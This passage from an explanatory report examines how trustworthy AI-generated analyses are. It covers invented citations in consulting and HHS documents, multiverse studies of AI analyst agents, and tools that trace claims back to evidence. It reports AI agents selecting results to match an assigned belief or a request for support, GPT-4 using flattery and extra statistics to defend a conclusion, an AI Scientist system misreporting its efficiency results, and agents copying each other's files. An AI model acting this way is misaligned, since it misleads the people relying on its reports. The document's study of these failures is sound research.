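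The government can also threaten a firm's future income by suspending it from its consulting panel. It did this to another company, McNair yellowSquares, in August 2024, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). Losing access to such a panel could cost a large firm far more than one instalment on a report.

Consulting reports other than Deloitte's Australian review have also contained invented sources. In 2025 journalists found invented citations in a report that Deloitte had written for a Canadian provincial government, and KPMG and PwC faced similar findings in 2026. Some of these findings come from a company that sells detection software and so benefits from publicity about such errors. This conflict of interest matters less than a drug company's interest in its own trials, because anyone can check the findings by looking up the references.

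### Seven citations for a new grant condition

The US Congress has funded grants to prevent teenage pregnancy since 2010 and provided $101 million for 2026. Most of the money, called Tier 1, is for copying programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. Tier 2 pays for developing and testing new ones.

On 23 June 2026 HHS published notices inviting applications under new conditions. One condition required programmes to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as the ability to understand how the body functions in a state of health. HHS wrote that girls who learn this are "much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". Three days later it sent letters cancelling the grants of 53 of the programme's 66 recipients, K-12 Dive reported. Those grants were due to run until 2028.

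Two counties, a Planned Parenthood organisation and the sex education advocacy group SIECUS sued in July. Kate Talmor, one of their lawyers, looked up the seven articles HHS had cited. The table is based on the plaintiffs' brief, published by the advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), and Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

| Articles | What the check found |
|---|---|
| 2 | No such article appears to exist |
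| 1 | Not in the journal cited. The author published a similar title elsewhere, about sexually transmitted infections in adults with several partners, but HHS cited it on how adolescents make decisions about sex |
| 1 | Not in the journal cited. A similar title elsewhere reviews family planning methods based on fertility awareness, and does not show that body literacy leads to abstinence |
| 1 | Not in the journal cited, though the author published a similar title elsewhere |
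| 2 | The plaintiffs did not challenge these |

The plaintiffs inferred that HHS had probably used AI to draft the notices. Judge Christopher Cooper called such citations "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", according to Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026). Neither the plaintiffs nor the judge established that HHS had used AI. A person could have placed an article in the wrong journal by copying a reference incorrectly. A copying error is much less likely to explain the two articles that do not exist, but a careless or dishonest human author could have invented them.

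The legal result is the same whether a model or an official wrote the footnotes, because HHS had to give reasons for its policy in either case.

### Why an agency must have reasons

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US court can set aside a federal agency's action if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The agency must have considered the relevant evidence and must show a rational connection between its findings and its decision. An agency that reverses an established policy must also acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it, and consider people who relied on the old policy.

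Congress gives agencies money and power for particular purposes. A judge has no mandate to decide how best to prevent teenage pregnancy, but can check whether the agency's reasons are real and relate to the purpose Congress set. Cooper wrote that HHS was entitled to its own views on teenage pregnancy, even on "whether it is worth preventing at all". But it could not impose unreasonable or unexplained conditions on grant recipients.

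Citations to nonexistent articles could not support the policy, which also had other problems. Congress reserved Tier 1 for programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". HHS acknowledged in its notice a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", and Cooper saw no sign that any body literacy programme had been proved effective. He also objected to teaching teenagers to avoid pregnancy without discussing unprotected sex and its alternatives.

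HHS asked for more time, arguing that an emergency hearing did not allow a full discussion and that a complete review would show its decision was reasonable. According to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs' Reply in Support of Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay* (2026), HHS did not defend the citations.

On 19 August, Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) barred HHS from implementing the new policy until the court makes a final decision. Cooper found only that the policy was "likely" unlawful. Techdirt's headline is misleading because the order concerns the grant policy and does not mention AI.

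Cooper did not restore the cancelled grants. HHS had argued that disputes about them were contract disputes, which belong in the Court of Federal Claims, and he thought that might be correct. In September the plaintiffs asked him to have the programme's funds held, according to Georgetown Law's (2026) list of filings.

### Contract and judicial review compared

In Australia, only the department could enforce the contract with Deloitte. Jobseekers would suffer if the review had missed a faulty rule, but they were not party to that contract. In the companion document, *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), Deloitte accepted no duty of care to anyone except the government.

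S&P's disclaimers failed in the Rembrandt case partly because its ratings were meant for investors. Deloitte's disclaimers would probably be harder to defeat, because it wrote its report for a department and jobseekers did not use the report to make decisions. A jobseeker who lost a payment would have to challenge the department rather than Deloitte.

A customer may also have little incentive to find faults. DEWR had commissioned the review, was already acting on its recommendations, and would have been embarrassed if they were discredited. An outsider, not the department, noticed the invented book. In the American case, the people harmed by the policy could sue, and their lawyers had good reason to check each footnote.

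Evidence found later also counts differently under the two routes. Deloitte replaced its invented references and kept its findings. A US court generally judges an agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave when it acted, and gives little weight to a later explanation even if it is well sourced, so HHS could not justify the June notices simply by finding better articles in August. Law & Crime describes another dispute over federal grants in which the administration announced cuts on 1 February 2026 and used AI on 5 February while "back-filling an explanation".

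Judicial review is also weak because an agency can try again after it loses. In October 2025 another judge struck down an earlier HHS policy for the same grants because the department had given no reasoning or evidence for it. HHS did not appeal, but less than nine months later it issued the new notices with several of the same requirements, and the organisations that depended on the grants had to go back to court.

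Neither route has fully compensated the people affected. DEWR got back part of its fee, but that doesn't compensate any jobseeker who was wrongly penalised. The American plaintiffs stopped the new policy 36 days after they sued, but Planned Parenthood of the Heartland had already announced it would lay off ten employees. Grant recipients may have to start a new case in the other court to recover the lost money.

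### What a citation check can find

Looking up references takes little enough effort that almost any recipient can do it. If a tenth of a report's references are invented, an official who looks up 20 at random has an 88% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). A clean sample does not rule out invented references, since even if 14% were invented, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about one time in 20. If a document has only seven citations, the official can check them all.

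The official should also search the original text for each quotation. That would have exposed the false court quotation in Deloitte's report, which mattered more than most of the footnotes.

But a source can exist and still not support the claim it is cited for. If HHS had named the right journals and titles for the three misplaced articles, a search of library catalogues would have confirmed that five of the seven cited sources exist. Someone would still have had to read the article on sexually transmitted infections to discover that it was about adults. Software that links each claim to its evidence could speed up this checking.

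Invented sources may also become a less useful warning sign. An AI system that searches a library database before it writes can avoid citing books that do not exist, but it can still misread real ones. Its report would look more trustworthy than Deloitte's first version but might not be more accurate.

A citation check also cannot detect a wrong analysis. A reviewer could cite every welfare law correctly and still overlook a line of software that applies last year's rule, which is the kind of fault the Ombudsman described. An analyst can make questionable choices with real data that a well-cited report may not reveal. If HHS had cited seven genuine articles showing that girls who learn body literacy are more likely to remain abstinent, every footnote would have passed the check, but HHS would still have had no proven programme for Tier 1 grantees to copy.

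## AI analysts given the same data: what a final report does not show

In a 2018 study, 29 teams of researchers analysed the same football dataset to find out whether referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence of bias and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the estimates ranged from 11% lower odds for dark-skinned players to almost three times the odds. The teams had made different but reasonable analytic choices. Someone who read only one of the 29 reports could not have known how widely the results varied.

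Such experiments used to be rare because they took so much work. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026) cites one in finance that involved 343 researchers and about 27 years of labour in total. AI agents can now analyse a dataset for a few dollars, so researchers have repeated the experiment with thousands of them. The results matter to the council with the job-training scheme because the agent that reported an 8% rise in earnings might have reported something else on another run.

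### Thousands of runs on three datasets

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents built on four language models a dataset, a hypothesis and a precisely defined quantity to estimate. The researchers used the football data, a randomised trial of AI assistance for programmers, and a long-running US election survey. Each agent cleaned the data, chose a statistical method, wrote and ran the code, and stated whether the results supported the hypothesis.

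The researchers framed the task in five ways. One prompt was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible and one called it plausible. Another asked the agent to look for supporting results within conventional practice. The last openly encouraged p-hacking, which means trying different analyses until one gives a significant result.

Another AI model then audited the full transcript of each of the 4,946 runs. It passed 67% of them and rejected the rest for faults such as inventing results or estimating the wrong quantity. Agents given the p-hacking prompt judged the hypothesis supported more often than agents given the most sceptical prompt, by 34 percentage points for the election survey and 66 for the programming trial. The auditor rejected 57% of the runs with the p-hacking prompt and 23% of those with the neutral one. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the p-hacking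 and sceptical prompts but did not eliminate it.

Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference. A council officer who mentions to the agent that the training scheme probably works may therefore do little harm, but asking it for evidence that the scheme works could produce a very different report.

Even with a neutral prompt, AI analysts can get different answers from the same data. In Cui and Alexander's *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026), six models wrote code to calculate how often departments in New Brunswick, Canada, reappointed people to public posts. The researchers ran every combination of model, prompt and settings ten times, for a total of 480 attempts. Identical instructions sometimes produced different estimates, even at the setting that should make a model most predictable. Small decisions about sorting records and handling missing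 values changed who counted as reappointed. In most completed runs, the reappointment rate had no significant relationship with the number of appointments, but a few runs could have led a reader to conclude that it did. The models could not look at their output and correct it, so agents that can might vary less.

### How a belief gets into the result

Agents may also reach opposite conclusions when nobody asks them for a particular answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had agents test whether immigration affects public support for welfare programmes, using survey data that human teams had already analysed. They told some agents that they were scientists who favoured tougher immigration laws, and others that they favoured more relaxed ones. They instructed all the agents to analyse the data rigorously. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models in ten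 rounds of ten, looking at the results after each round, and then chose one analysis to report.

The pro-immigration agents tended to report that immigration increases support for welfare, while the anti-immigration agents tended to report that it reduces support. For each one-point rise in immigrants' share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human teams with opposing views had differed by 2.8 points. The researchers found similar splits on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

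They also shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years, which removed any real relationship with welfare attitudes. The two groups still disagreed by 0.8 points in the direction of their assigned beliefs, so that gap must have come from the agents' choices.

Because the researchers had logged every analysis, they could see how the bias developed. In the first round, the two groups got nearly identical results. Their results diverged as each agent used its earlier results to decide what to try next. One important choice was how to measure immigration. Analyses that used the share of residents born abroad usually gave negative results, while those that used the rate of new arrivals gave positive results more often. The pro-immigration agents were more likely to use the rate of new arrivals.

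The agents also interpreted the same result differently. When a simple analysis gave a small negative estimate, one anti-immigration agent treated it as a finding, while a pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and decided to adjust for them. The suspicion was reasonable, but the anti-immigration agent had the same reason to adjust and did not.

The agents then widened the gap when they chose which result to report. On average, the result an agent chose was closer to its assigned belief than the analyses in its last round were. Exploration and selection both contributed substantially on all four questions, and neither required an agent to invent a number.

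Another experiment found that a stated belief had less effect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same immigration question to two newer agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. Telling the agents to believe that immigration strongly reduces support for welfare barely changed their average estimates. The hypothesis was supported in 5 of 20 Claude Code runs, up from 2 of 20, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

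The newer models may explain part of this difference, but the tasks also differed. Miao and colleagues made each agent pick a single result from 100. They also pushed it harder than stating a belief alone would, by telling it to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible and reminding it of its perspective before every round.

Alizadeh and colleagues then asked the agents more directly to select the results that best matched the hypothesis. Claude Code supported it in 18 of 20 runs, up from 2, although its estimates hardly changed. The number of supporting runs from Codex rose only from 3 to 5.

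The biased prompt mostly changed how Claude Code turned estimates into a verdict. With the neutral prompt, 11 of its 20 plans included a rule for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the biased prompt, only 8 did, and in most of the runs without such a rule, Claude Code declared the hypothesis supported. A reader could have checked every coefficient in those reports without finding an error, because the bias was in the sentence that summed them up.

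### Why reviewers did not catch it

Miao and colleagues gave summaries of their agents' 160 reported analyses to an AI reviewer from a different company. It found no major methodological error in 137 of them (86%), and it passed analyses from the opposing sides at similar rates. People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields then reviewed 40 of the analyses, with three reviewers for each, without knowing that AI had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 of the 40.

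The reviewers may well have been right. They had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend each analysis, and most of the analyses probably were defensible. But the reviewers could not see the other 99 analyses the agent had run, so they could not tell that it had picked a convenient one.

A written report also often leaves out decisions made within the analysis it presents. Balaji and colleagues compared the code and text of 204 AI analyses and 19 human analyses of the football data. From the text alone, they could recover about 64% of the decisions in the AI analysts' code and 53% of those in the humans' code. The decision that best explained the AI analysts' verdicts was how they estimated standard errors, which measure a result's uncertainty. A council officer would probably skip that detail even if the report mentioned it.

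AI reviewers can also comment on a report without bringing the analysts' answers closer together. Gao and Xiao had 150 Claude Code agents study ten years of trading in a large fund that tracks the US stock market. One of six questions was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it grew by a median of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both answers can be right, because traders can spend more dollars on fewer shares if the price rises.

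The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents. Their disagreement on this and the other five questions barely changed, although 42% of them switched to a different measure. Next, Gao and Xiao showed them the five top-rated reports, after which the agents were no longer independent sources. Disagreement fell by 80% to 99% among agents whose measures converged, apparently because they copied the examples. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

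Agents that work separately can also agree for a poor reason. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents from OpenAI, 34 of them measured volume in shares. A recipient that used only those agents would have seen almost complete agreement and might never have learned that measuring volume in dollars reverses the answer.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose the m-value (short for "multiverse value"), which measures how unusual a reported result is compared with the results of other reasonable analyses of the same data. To estimate it, they have many agents with opposing and neutral starting views analyse the data and log everything they try. A reviewer removes analyses with major errors. The m-value is based on the share of the remaining analyses that give a result at least as extreme as the reported one.

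Suppose the council obtains 1,000 plausible analyses of its training scheme, and 18 of them find that earnings rose by 8% or more. The m-value is 18/1,000, or 0.018. This version counts only unusually high results. For claims that could be extreme in either direction, Miao and colleagues double the smaller of the two tails:

*m* = 2 × min(share of results at or below the reported one, share at or above it)

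That would make the council's figure 0.036, so a supplier that quotes an m-value should state which version it used.

The more familiar p-value, which determines whether a result counts as statistically significant, allows for chance variation in the data under one fixed analysis. The m-value allows for different analyses of the same data. An 8% rise could have a p-value of 0.001 and an m-value of 0.018. Chance in the sample would then be an unlikely explanation for the rise, but the analyst's choices could still account for much of it.

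An m-value is an estimate. If the 1,000 analyses were independent, an m-value of 0.018 would have a margin of error of about 0.008. The true uncertainty would be larger, because each agent contributes many related analyses.

Miao and colleagues calculated two-sided m-values for 897 analyses by 42 human teams. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the agents' collection, about 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. One team reported an estimate more than 12 standard errors below zero, which is overwhelming evidence by the usual test, yet its m-value was 0.03. Miao and colleagues consider the pattern consistent with substantial selective reporting.

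But the agents may have missed some of the analyses that people run. About a fifth of the human analyses used types of statistical model that none of the agents' analyses used. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, all 150 agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in the earlier finance study, although the instructions' wording may have encouraged this. An honest analysis that agents rarely run could therefore look extreme when compared with theirs.

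Even the best analysis can have a low m-value. In the kidney-stone comparison, suppose 980 of 1,000 agents pooled all the patients and concluded that PCNL worked better, while 20 separated small stones from large ones and concluded that surgery did. Separating the stones is the better analysis, but it would have a one-sided m-value of about 0.02, while the misleading pooled analysis would look typical. A recipient should therefore treat a low m-value as a reason to ask the supplier why it chose that analysis.

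### Ten papers that reproduced perfectly

Gao and Xiao also built a more economical system and tested it on ten papers from a leading management journal. One agent listed the choices the authors could have made differently. Another rejected invalid options and chose the appropriate significance test before anyone saw a result. Other agents ran the remaining combinations and checked the code.

The system reproduced the main estimates of all ten papers. It then counted a conclusion as surviving an alternative analysis if the effect kept its direction and remained statistically significant. The table shows six of the papers.

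| Paper | Analyses with the same direction | Analyses in which the conclusion survived | What the agents found |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (main result) | 100% | 67% | It survived every analysis that used the authors' preferred form of the model |
| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the surviving analyses also showed an "effect" before the treatment began |
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect was real but probably about half the published size |
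| C | 95% | 3% | The paper understated its uncertainty |
| H | 77% | 0% | The result was not significant in a test based on the study's actual random assignment |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published estimate came entirely from comparisons with units that had already been treated |

Paper C shows that a reproducible result can still mislead. The treatment it studied applied to whole geographic areas, but the paper calculated its uncertainty as if smaller units within each area provided independent evidence. If a town introduces a new rule for all its shops, ten shops there are not ten independent tests of the rule. When the agents allowed for this, the p-value of the paper's own analysis rose from below 0.001 to 0.150, although most of the alternative estimates kept the same direction.

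Five of the ten papers contained an explicit claim of robustness that their own data did not support. One said that calculating uncertainty a different way made no difference, but every main result lost statistical significance when it was calculated that way.

Gao and Xiao's verdicts also depended on analytical choices. When another company's model repeated the whole exercise, it reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. It used a different significance test for Paper H, and the conclusion survived in 38% of analyses instead of none. For another paper, it never proposed an adjustment that the first system had treated as essential, and the conclusion survived in 46% of analyses instead of 10%.

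Only five of the papers came from a random draw, so these results do not show how often published conclusions are fragile. Gao and Xiao kept the papers' identities and the detailed assessments confidential to protect the authors. Readers therefore also have to trust these conclusions without seeing the data behind them.

### What to ask for and what a rerun costs

A recipient can ask the supplier of an AI-generated analysis for records that would expose much of this hidden selection:

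- all the prompts, including any standing instructions that the supplier gave the agent
- the number of runs that the supplier started, including those it abandoned
- logs of every analysis that the agents tried, with the results
- the rule for deciding what would count as support, with proof that it came before the results
- the code and data, or confidential access to them for an independent analyst

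Bertran and colleagues argue that analysts should disclose their prompts as routinely as their code and data. The biased instruction to Claude Code is a reason to do so, since it raised the number of supporting verdicts from 2 to 18.

The number of runs matters because even a complete, accurate log of one run does not show the others. If 10% of neutral runs support a hypothesis, as 2 of Claude Code's 20 did, someone who runs the agent ten times has about a 65% chance of getting at least one supporting report (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Miao and colleagues paid about $1.68 and waited roughly 15 minutes for each run, so ten would cost about $17. The council could ask the model's provider for the supplier's usage records and compare them with the number of runs the supplier declared.

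Researchers traditionally guard against this kind of search by preregistration, which means publishing their analysis plan before they collect data. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that this does not work well when the research relies on a language model that is already available, because a researcher can try many versions of the analysis first and then register the one that succeeded. The paper proposes registering a plan for a model that does not exist yet. The council has a similar problem if the supplier already holds the earnings data. If the council holds them, it can wait to release them until the supplier has submitted its plan.

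Exact numbers are hard to reproduce without the original code. Alizadeh and colleagues asked AI agents to reproduce 72 published estimates. With the original code, the agents matched all of them except for an apparent misprint in the published table. With only a description of the methods, they matched about 1% or fewer exactly, although Claude Code got the direction and significance right for 69% and Codex for 78%. The description left out choices such as how to treat people who did not state their income.

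A recipient who has the data can commission new analyses. Miao and colleagues spent about $100 to build the whole collection behind their immigration m-values. Gao and Xiao's assessments had a median cost of $56 and a median agent time of 3.2 hours per paper. These figures leave out the time people spend preparing data and judging the results, but they are tiny compared with 27 years of human labour. A council about to spend millions on a training scheme can afford this check.

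The council would get more from the reruns if it specified the question precisely, for example by asking about annual earnings two years after training. It should use a neutral prompt and, as Cui and Alexander advise, models from at least two companies. It should also keep the agents from accessing each other's files, because in Gao and Xiao's trial runs, agents that could do so found the files and copied the results.

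Leaving the whole job to AI would be risky. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), AI-led teams were worse than AI-assisted teams at assessing whether social science research was reproducible, and the assisted teams did no better than people working without AI. More recent agents might do better, but someone still has to decide what a disagreement between analyses means.

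### Deciding which analyses count

Most of these experiments used models from early 2026 or before. Newer models probably make fewer technical mistakes, but that would not necessarily make them more trustworthy. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) distinguishes between analysts who are unable to find the truth and those who let something other than the evidence shape their conclusions. Claude Opus 4.7 was among the more capable models in these studies, yet it was the one that changed its verdicts when Alizadeh and colleagues asked for supporting results.

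The experiments also covered few subjects. The most detailed results from Miao and colleagues and those from Alizadeh and colleagues come from the same immigration survey, and the football study's conclusions may have been in the models' training data. Real clients seldom tell an agent what kind of scientist to be. They are more likely to mention what they hope to find, and similar framing had only a modest effect in Bertran and colleagues' experiment.

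Every count of "plausible" analyses depends on who decides what is plausible. Miao and colleagues' human reviewers agreed only weakly with one another, and the AI reviewer matched their majority verdict on 28 of 40 analyses. Bertran and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to audit the work of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself. A result can look robust because a strict reviewer rejected the analyses that contradict it, or fragile because a lenient reviewer accepted bad ones.

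For the council, much would depend on whom the agents compared the trainees with. People who sign up for training may be more motivated than those who don't, and might have earned more even without the scheme. If most agents ignored this, the council could receive a thousand analyses with the same flaw, and the m-value of the 8% figure might look ordinary. Finding the flaw would require someone who knows how the scheme recruited its trainees.

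## Reports that link each claim to its evidence

A recipient who doubts a figure is more likely to ask the AI "Are you sure?" and judge its answer than to commission many competing analyses.

*How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* (Walsh) describes an experiment in which 72 consultants at Boston Consulting Group used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies. When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 produced more statistics to support it. When they persisted, its replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the same conclusion. One reply blamed a consultant for not providing any financial data. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, perhaps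 because Walsh counts only those who tried to check GPT-4's answers.

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and other models have shown the opposite fault. *Not One Belief* (2026) cites an experiment in which asking models "Are you sure?" made them change their answers and become less accurate. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), a similar challenge hardly affected OpenAI's o3-mini, while Meta's Llama 3.1 changed its answers most often. Newer models may change their answers less often, but that alone is little help. As *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) points out, a model that concedes less often will reject good objections as well as bad ones.

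When a model keeps its answer after being challenged, that is evidence the answer is right only if the model keeps right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose it keeps 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. If an answer had a 50% chance of being right before the challenge, the model keeping it would raise that chance only to about 53%.

Asking a model for its reasons may not help either. *Correction or Manipulation?* cites research in which models' written reasoning left out hints that had influenced their answers, and some models denied using a hint when asked. In the voice conversations studied in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a model kept up its rapport with users as its arguments grew weaker, and the users found the arguments about as persuasive as before. The researchers who ran the consultants' experiment advise people to check facts outside the chat, which is much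 easier if the report shows where each claim came from.

### Four measures of a checkable report

It is hard to check an AI agent's claims from a log of everything it did. Rasheed and colleagues give the example of The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. It tried to reduce the computation needed to train a model. Its method used 23% more computation and took 18% longer, but its paper reported improved efficiency because accuracy had risen. Evaluators had to read code and logs for hours to find the discrepancy.

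In February 2026 Rasheed and colleagues proposed a standard called Auditable Autonomous Research, which has four measures. It requires that an independent reviewer be able to check a report's claims without rerunning the experiments, and with far less effort than it took to produce them. Suppose the council's report on its job-training scheme makes ten claims, with twelve citations in total.

| Measure | Formula | The council's report | Score |
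|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance coverage | Claims with a complete trail to their sources ÷ all claims | 8 of 10 | 0.80 |
| Provenance soundness | Citations whose source supports the claim ÷ all citations | 9 of 12 | 0.75 |
| Contradiction transparency | Conflicts between sources that the report discloses ÷ all conflicts between its sources | 1 of 4 | 0.25 |
| Audit effort | Minutes an expert spends checking a sample of claims ÷ claims in the sample | 25 minutes for 5 claims | 5 minutes |

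Two claims are not linked to any evidence, including one that local employers value the scheme. Three citations lead to real documents that do not support the claims, perhaps because they evaluated a different kind of training. The sources disagree on four points, including whether the gains last, but the report mentions only one of these disagreements.

To calculate soundness, a checker scores how strongly each source supports the claim that cites it, from 0 to 1, and counts the citations that score above a threshold:

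*soundness* = (citations with *support score* > *threshold*) ÷ (all citations)

The threshold can change the result. If nine of the twelve citations score above 0.5 but only six score above 0.8, soundness is 0.75 at the lower threshold and 0.50 at the higher one. A council comparing two suppliers should make sure both suppliers used the same threshold and checker.

The measures also give every claim equal weight. A score of 0.80 for coverage is reassuring if the two untraceable claims are about the scheme's history, but not if one of them is the 8% rise in earnings. A more serious weakness is that contradiction transparency counts only conflicts between sources the agent retrieved. An agent that never found the one unfavourable evaluation could get a perfect score. Rasheed and colleagues illustrated their measures with an invented report of three claims, so it is also unclear how well the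 measures work on real reports.

### From a payments file to a sentence

For claims that come from data, the trail has to pass through a calculation. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VeriGraph*, trained a small model to build such a trail while it works. In one test, they gave it seven files, including a table of 138,236 card payments made in 2023, and asked for a report on notable points in the data. One claim in that report was that payments with a certain code had a 42.28% rate of fraudulent disputes. The claim reached the text in four steps:

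1. The agent loaded the table. Each row describes one payment and includes a category code, ACI, and a field that records whether there was a fraudulent dispute.
2. It wrote code that grouped the payments by ACI code and calculated each group's size and dispute rate. Code G came top, with a rate of 0.4228 over 25,463 payments. VeriGraph automatically recorded which stored values the code had read and which it had created.
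3. The agent used a command called *bind* to attach a sentence to those values. It wrote a template with blanks for the code, the rate and the count, and the software filled them in: "ACI code 'G' has a dispute rate of 42.28% over 25463 transactions". The command fails if the values do not exist.
4. It used a second command, *infer*, to combine this claim with two others, about credit cards and one merchant's card payments. The conclusion was that fraud risk is concentrated in these channels. VeriGraph stored the three premises and the agent's reasoning with the conclusion.

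A reader who doubts the 42.28% can go from the sentence to the few lines of code that produced the figure. The report's figures are also consistent. A rate of 42.28% over 25,463 payments gives about 10,766 disputes, and the overall rate of 7.79% over 138,236 payments gives about 10,769. Nearly all the disputes must therefore involve code G, which matches the report's rate of 0.00% for every other code.

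But this also reveals a flaw in the fourth step. The report gives a dispute rate of 10.65% for credit cards and 0.00% for other cards, so nearly all the disputes involve both credit cards and code G. The agent described its premises as independent signs of concentrated risk, but two of them are about the same disputes.

Other claims in the report can be traced to their evidence but are still misleading. One is that 8 a.m. has the highest dispute rate between 8 and 10 a.m., at 6.43%. That rate is below the average for the whole dataset, though the claim sounds like a warning. Another is that fee rates range from 10% to 99%, with a mean of 54.3%. No shop would accept cards if it lost half of each sale in fees, so the agent probably misread the units in the fee file. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that *bind* guarantees where a value came from but not that its description is true.

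The 42.28% figure could mislead a finance director because it is a share of payments, not of money. If the disputed payments were mostly small, the share of money in dispute would be much lower. A reader who thinks to check can easily see this from the trail, because the code counts rows and never adds up amounts.

Jin and colleagues also split their system's answers to several sets of test questions into single claims and used another model to check whether the recorded evidence supported each one. The evidence supported 87.6% of the claims, compared with 78.5% for the best conventional agent, which used GPT-5.4. In a version trained without complete worked examples, the share rose to 95.0% but the overall score for answering the questions fell by about half, so a high share of supported claims does not guarantee good answers.

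### Right number, wrong account

Financial reports are a harder test because a number's meaning often depends on rules that are not printed beside it. In *NumTrace*, Zhu, White and colleagues (2026) asked three AI agents 540 questions about US company filings. One was how many shares in the games company Take-Two Interactive the Point72 investment group held at the end of 2022. GPT-6 Astra answered 256. The filing does list 256 shares for one firm in the group, but the whole group held 2,854,645.

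Zhu and colleagues call this a "right number, wrong account" error. The agent copies a figure correctly, or calculates correctly from copied figures, but the result applies to a different company, period, unit or concept from the one in the claim. To detect such errors, they checked separately whether each number matched its source and whether it meant what the agent said.

| Model | Number matches its source | Number means what the claim says | Right number, wrong account |
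|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 94.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 84.6% | 14.9% |

These errors made up 68% to 82% of each agent's failing claims and were most common in questions about the combined holdings of related investment firms. On those questions, about 91% of the claims had a number that matched its source, but fewer than half had the right meaning. Only nine groups of firms were suitable for these questions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

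A reader might realise that 256 shares is too few for a large investment group, but would find Claude's error about Broadcom much harder to catch. Claude answered that Prudential's group held 23,240,649 shares in the company, when the correct total was 28,526,203. The agent had again reported one firm's holding as the group's. Someone who searched the filing for Claude's number would have found it and might have stopped checking.

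The agents' basic search tool often missed some of the passages they needed, so agents with better tools might do better. The automatic scoring was also imperfect. After Zhu and colleagues corrected faults in it, the share of Claude's claims scored as having the right meaning rose from 70.8% to 93.8%, although Claude's answers had not changed. A financial analyst then reviewed 360 claims by hand, including 14 about groups of firms that the software had passed for meaning. The analyst judged 11 of those 14 wrong.

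### How often the cited source supports the claim

Many AI reports summarise documents instead of analysing data. Rasheed and colleagues cite an earlier audit of such systems in which between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. They blame the inaccurate citations on search tools that look for passages on the same topic as a claim, as many do. Such a tool can return a study showing that a treatment failed when the claim is that it worked.

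Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, tested the three highest-ranked open-source research agents as of May 2026. Each system divides the work among several agents. Some search the web and summarise what they find, others write notes with citations, and one assembles the final report. For a sample of sentences, the researchers checked whether the agent's own input supported the sentence and whether the agent had passed on the right citations.

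The agent that assembles the report made a mistake in 16.8% of its sampled sentences in MS-Agent, 30.9% in Nvidia's AI-Q, and 92.5% in TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. Many of these mistakes were missing or incomplete citations for statements that the agent's input did support. In AI-Q, about 31% of the agent's mistakes were statements that its input did not support. These figures exclude errors inherited from other agents, so the final reports may contain more errors.

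AI-Q's search agent had an error rate of 62% when it summarised all the results of a search together, compared with between 0.9% and 14.9% for agents that summarised one document at a time. The researchers gave AI-Q's assembling agent original extracts instead of other agents' notes, and told it not to use uncited information. Together these changes raised the share of claims with adequate citations by 5%. A council could ask its supplier to work the same way, which would also give its staff extracts to read.

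*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) found that a small model that can run on a personal device also cited sources more accurately when it was given more of their text. The share of its cited claims that the source supported rose from 45% to 58%. Giving the model the ideal sources, instead of those it had found, did not raise the share above 58%, because the model often misreported even the right document.

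Missing records can be a bigger problem than wrong ones. In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) audited the work of three existing AI research systems and one of their own. They checked whether the cited literature supported the ideas, whether the code matched the method described, and whether the experiments supported the conclusions. Of 344 checks on the existing systems, 14 (4%) found a clear mismatch, but 172 (50%) could not be settled from the records. Counting only the mismatches would therefore make these systems look much more reliable than the records can show. For the team's own system, which keeps links between evidence and claims as it works, the figures were 1% and 7%. The team had an interest in that result because they were auditing their own product, but the large number of unsettled checks on the existing systems is still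 a concern.

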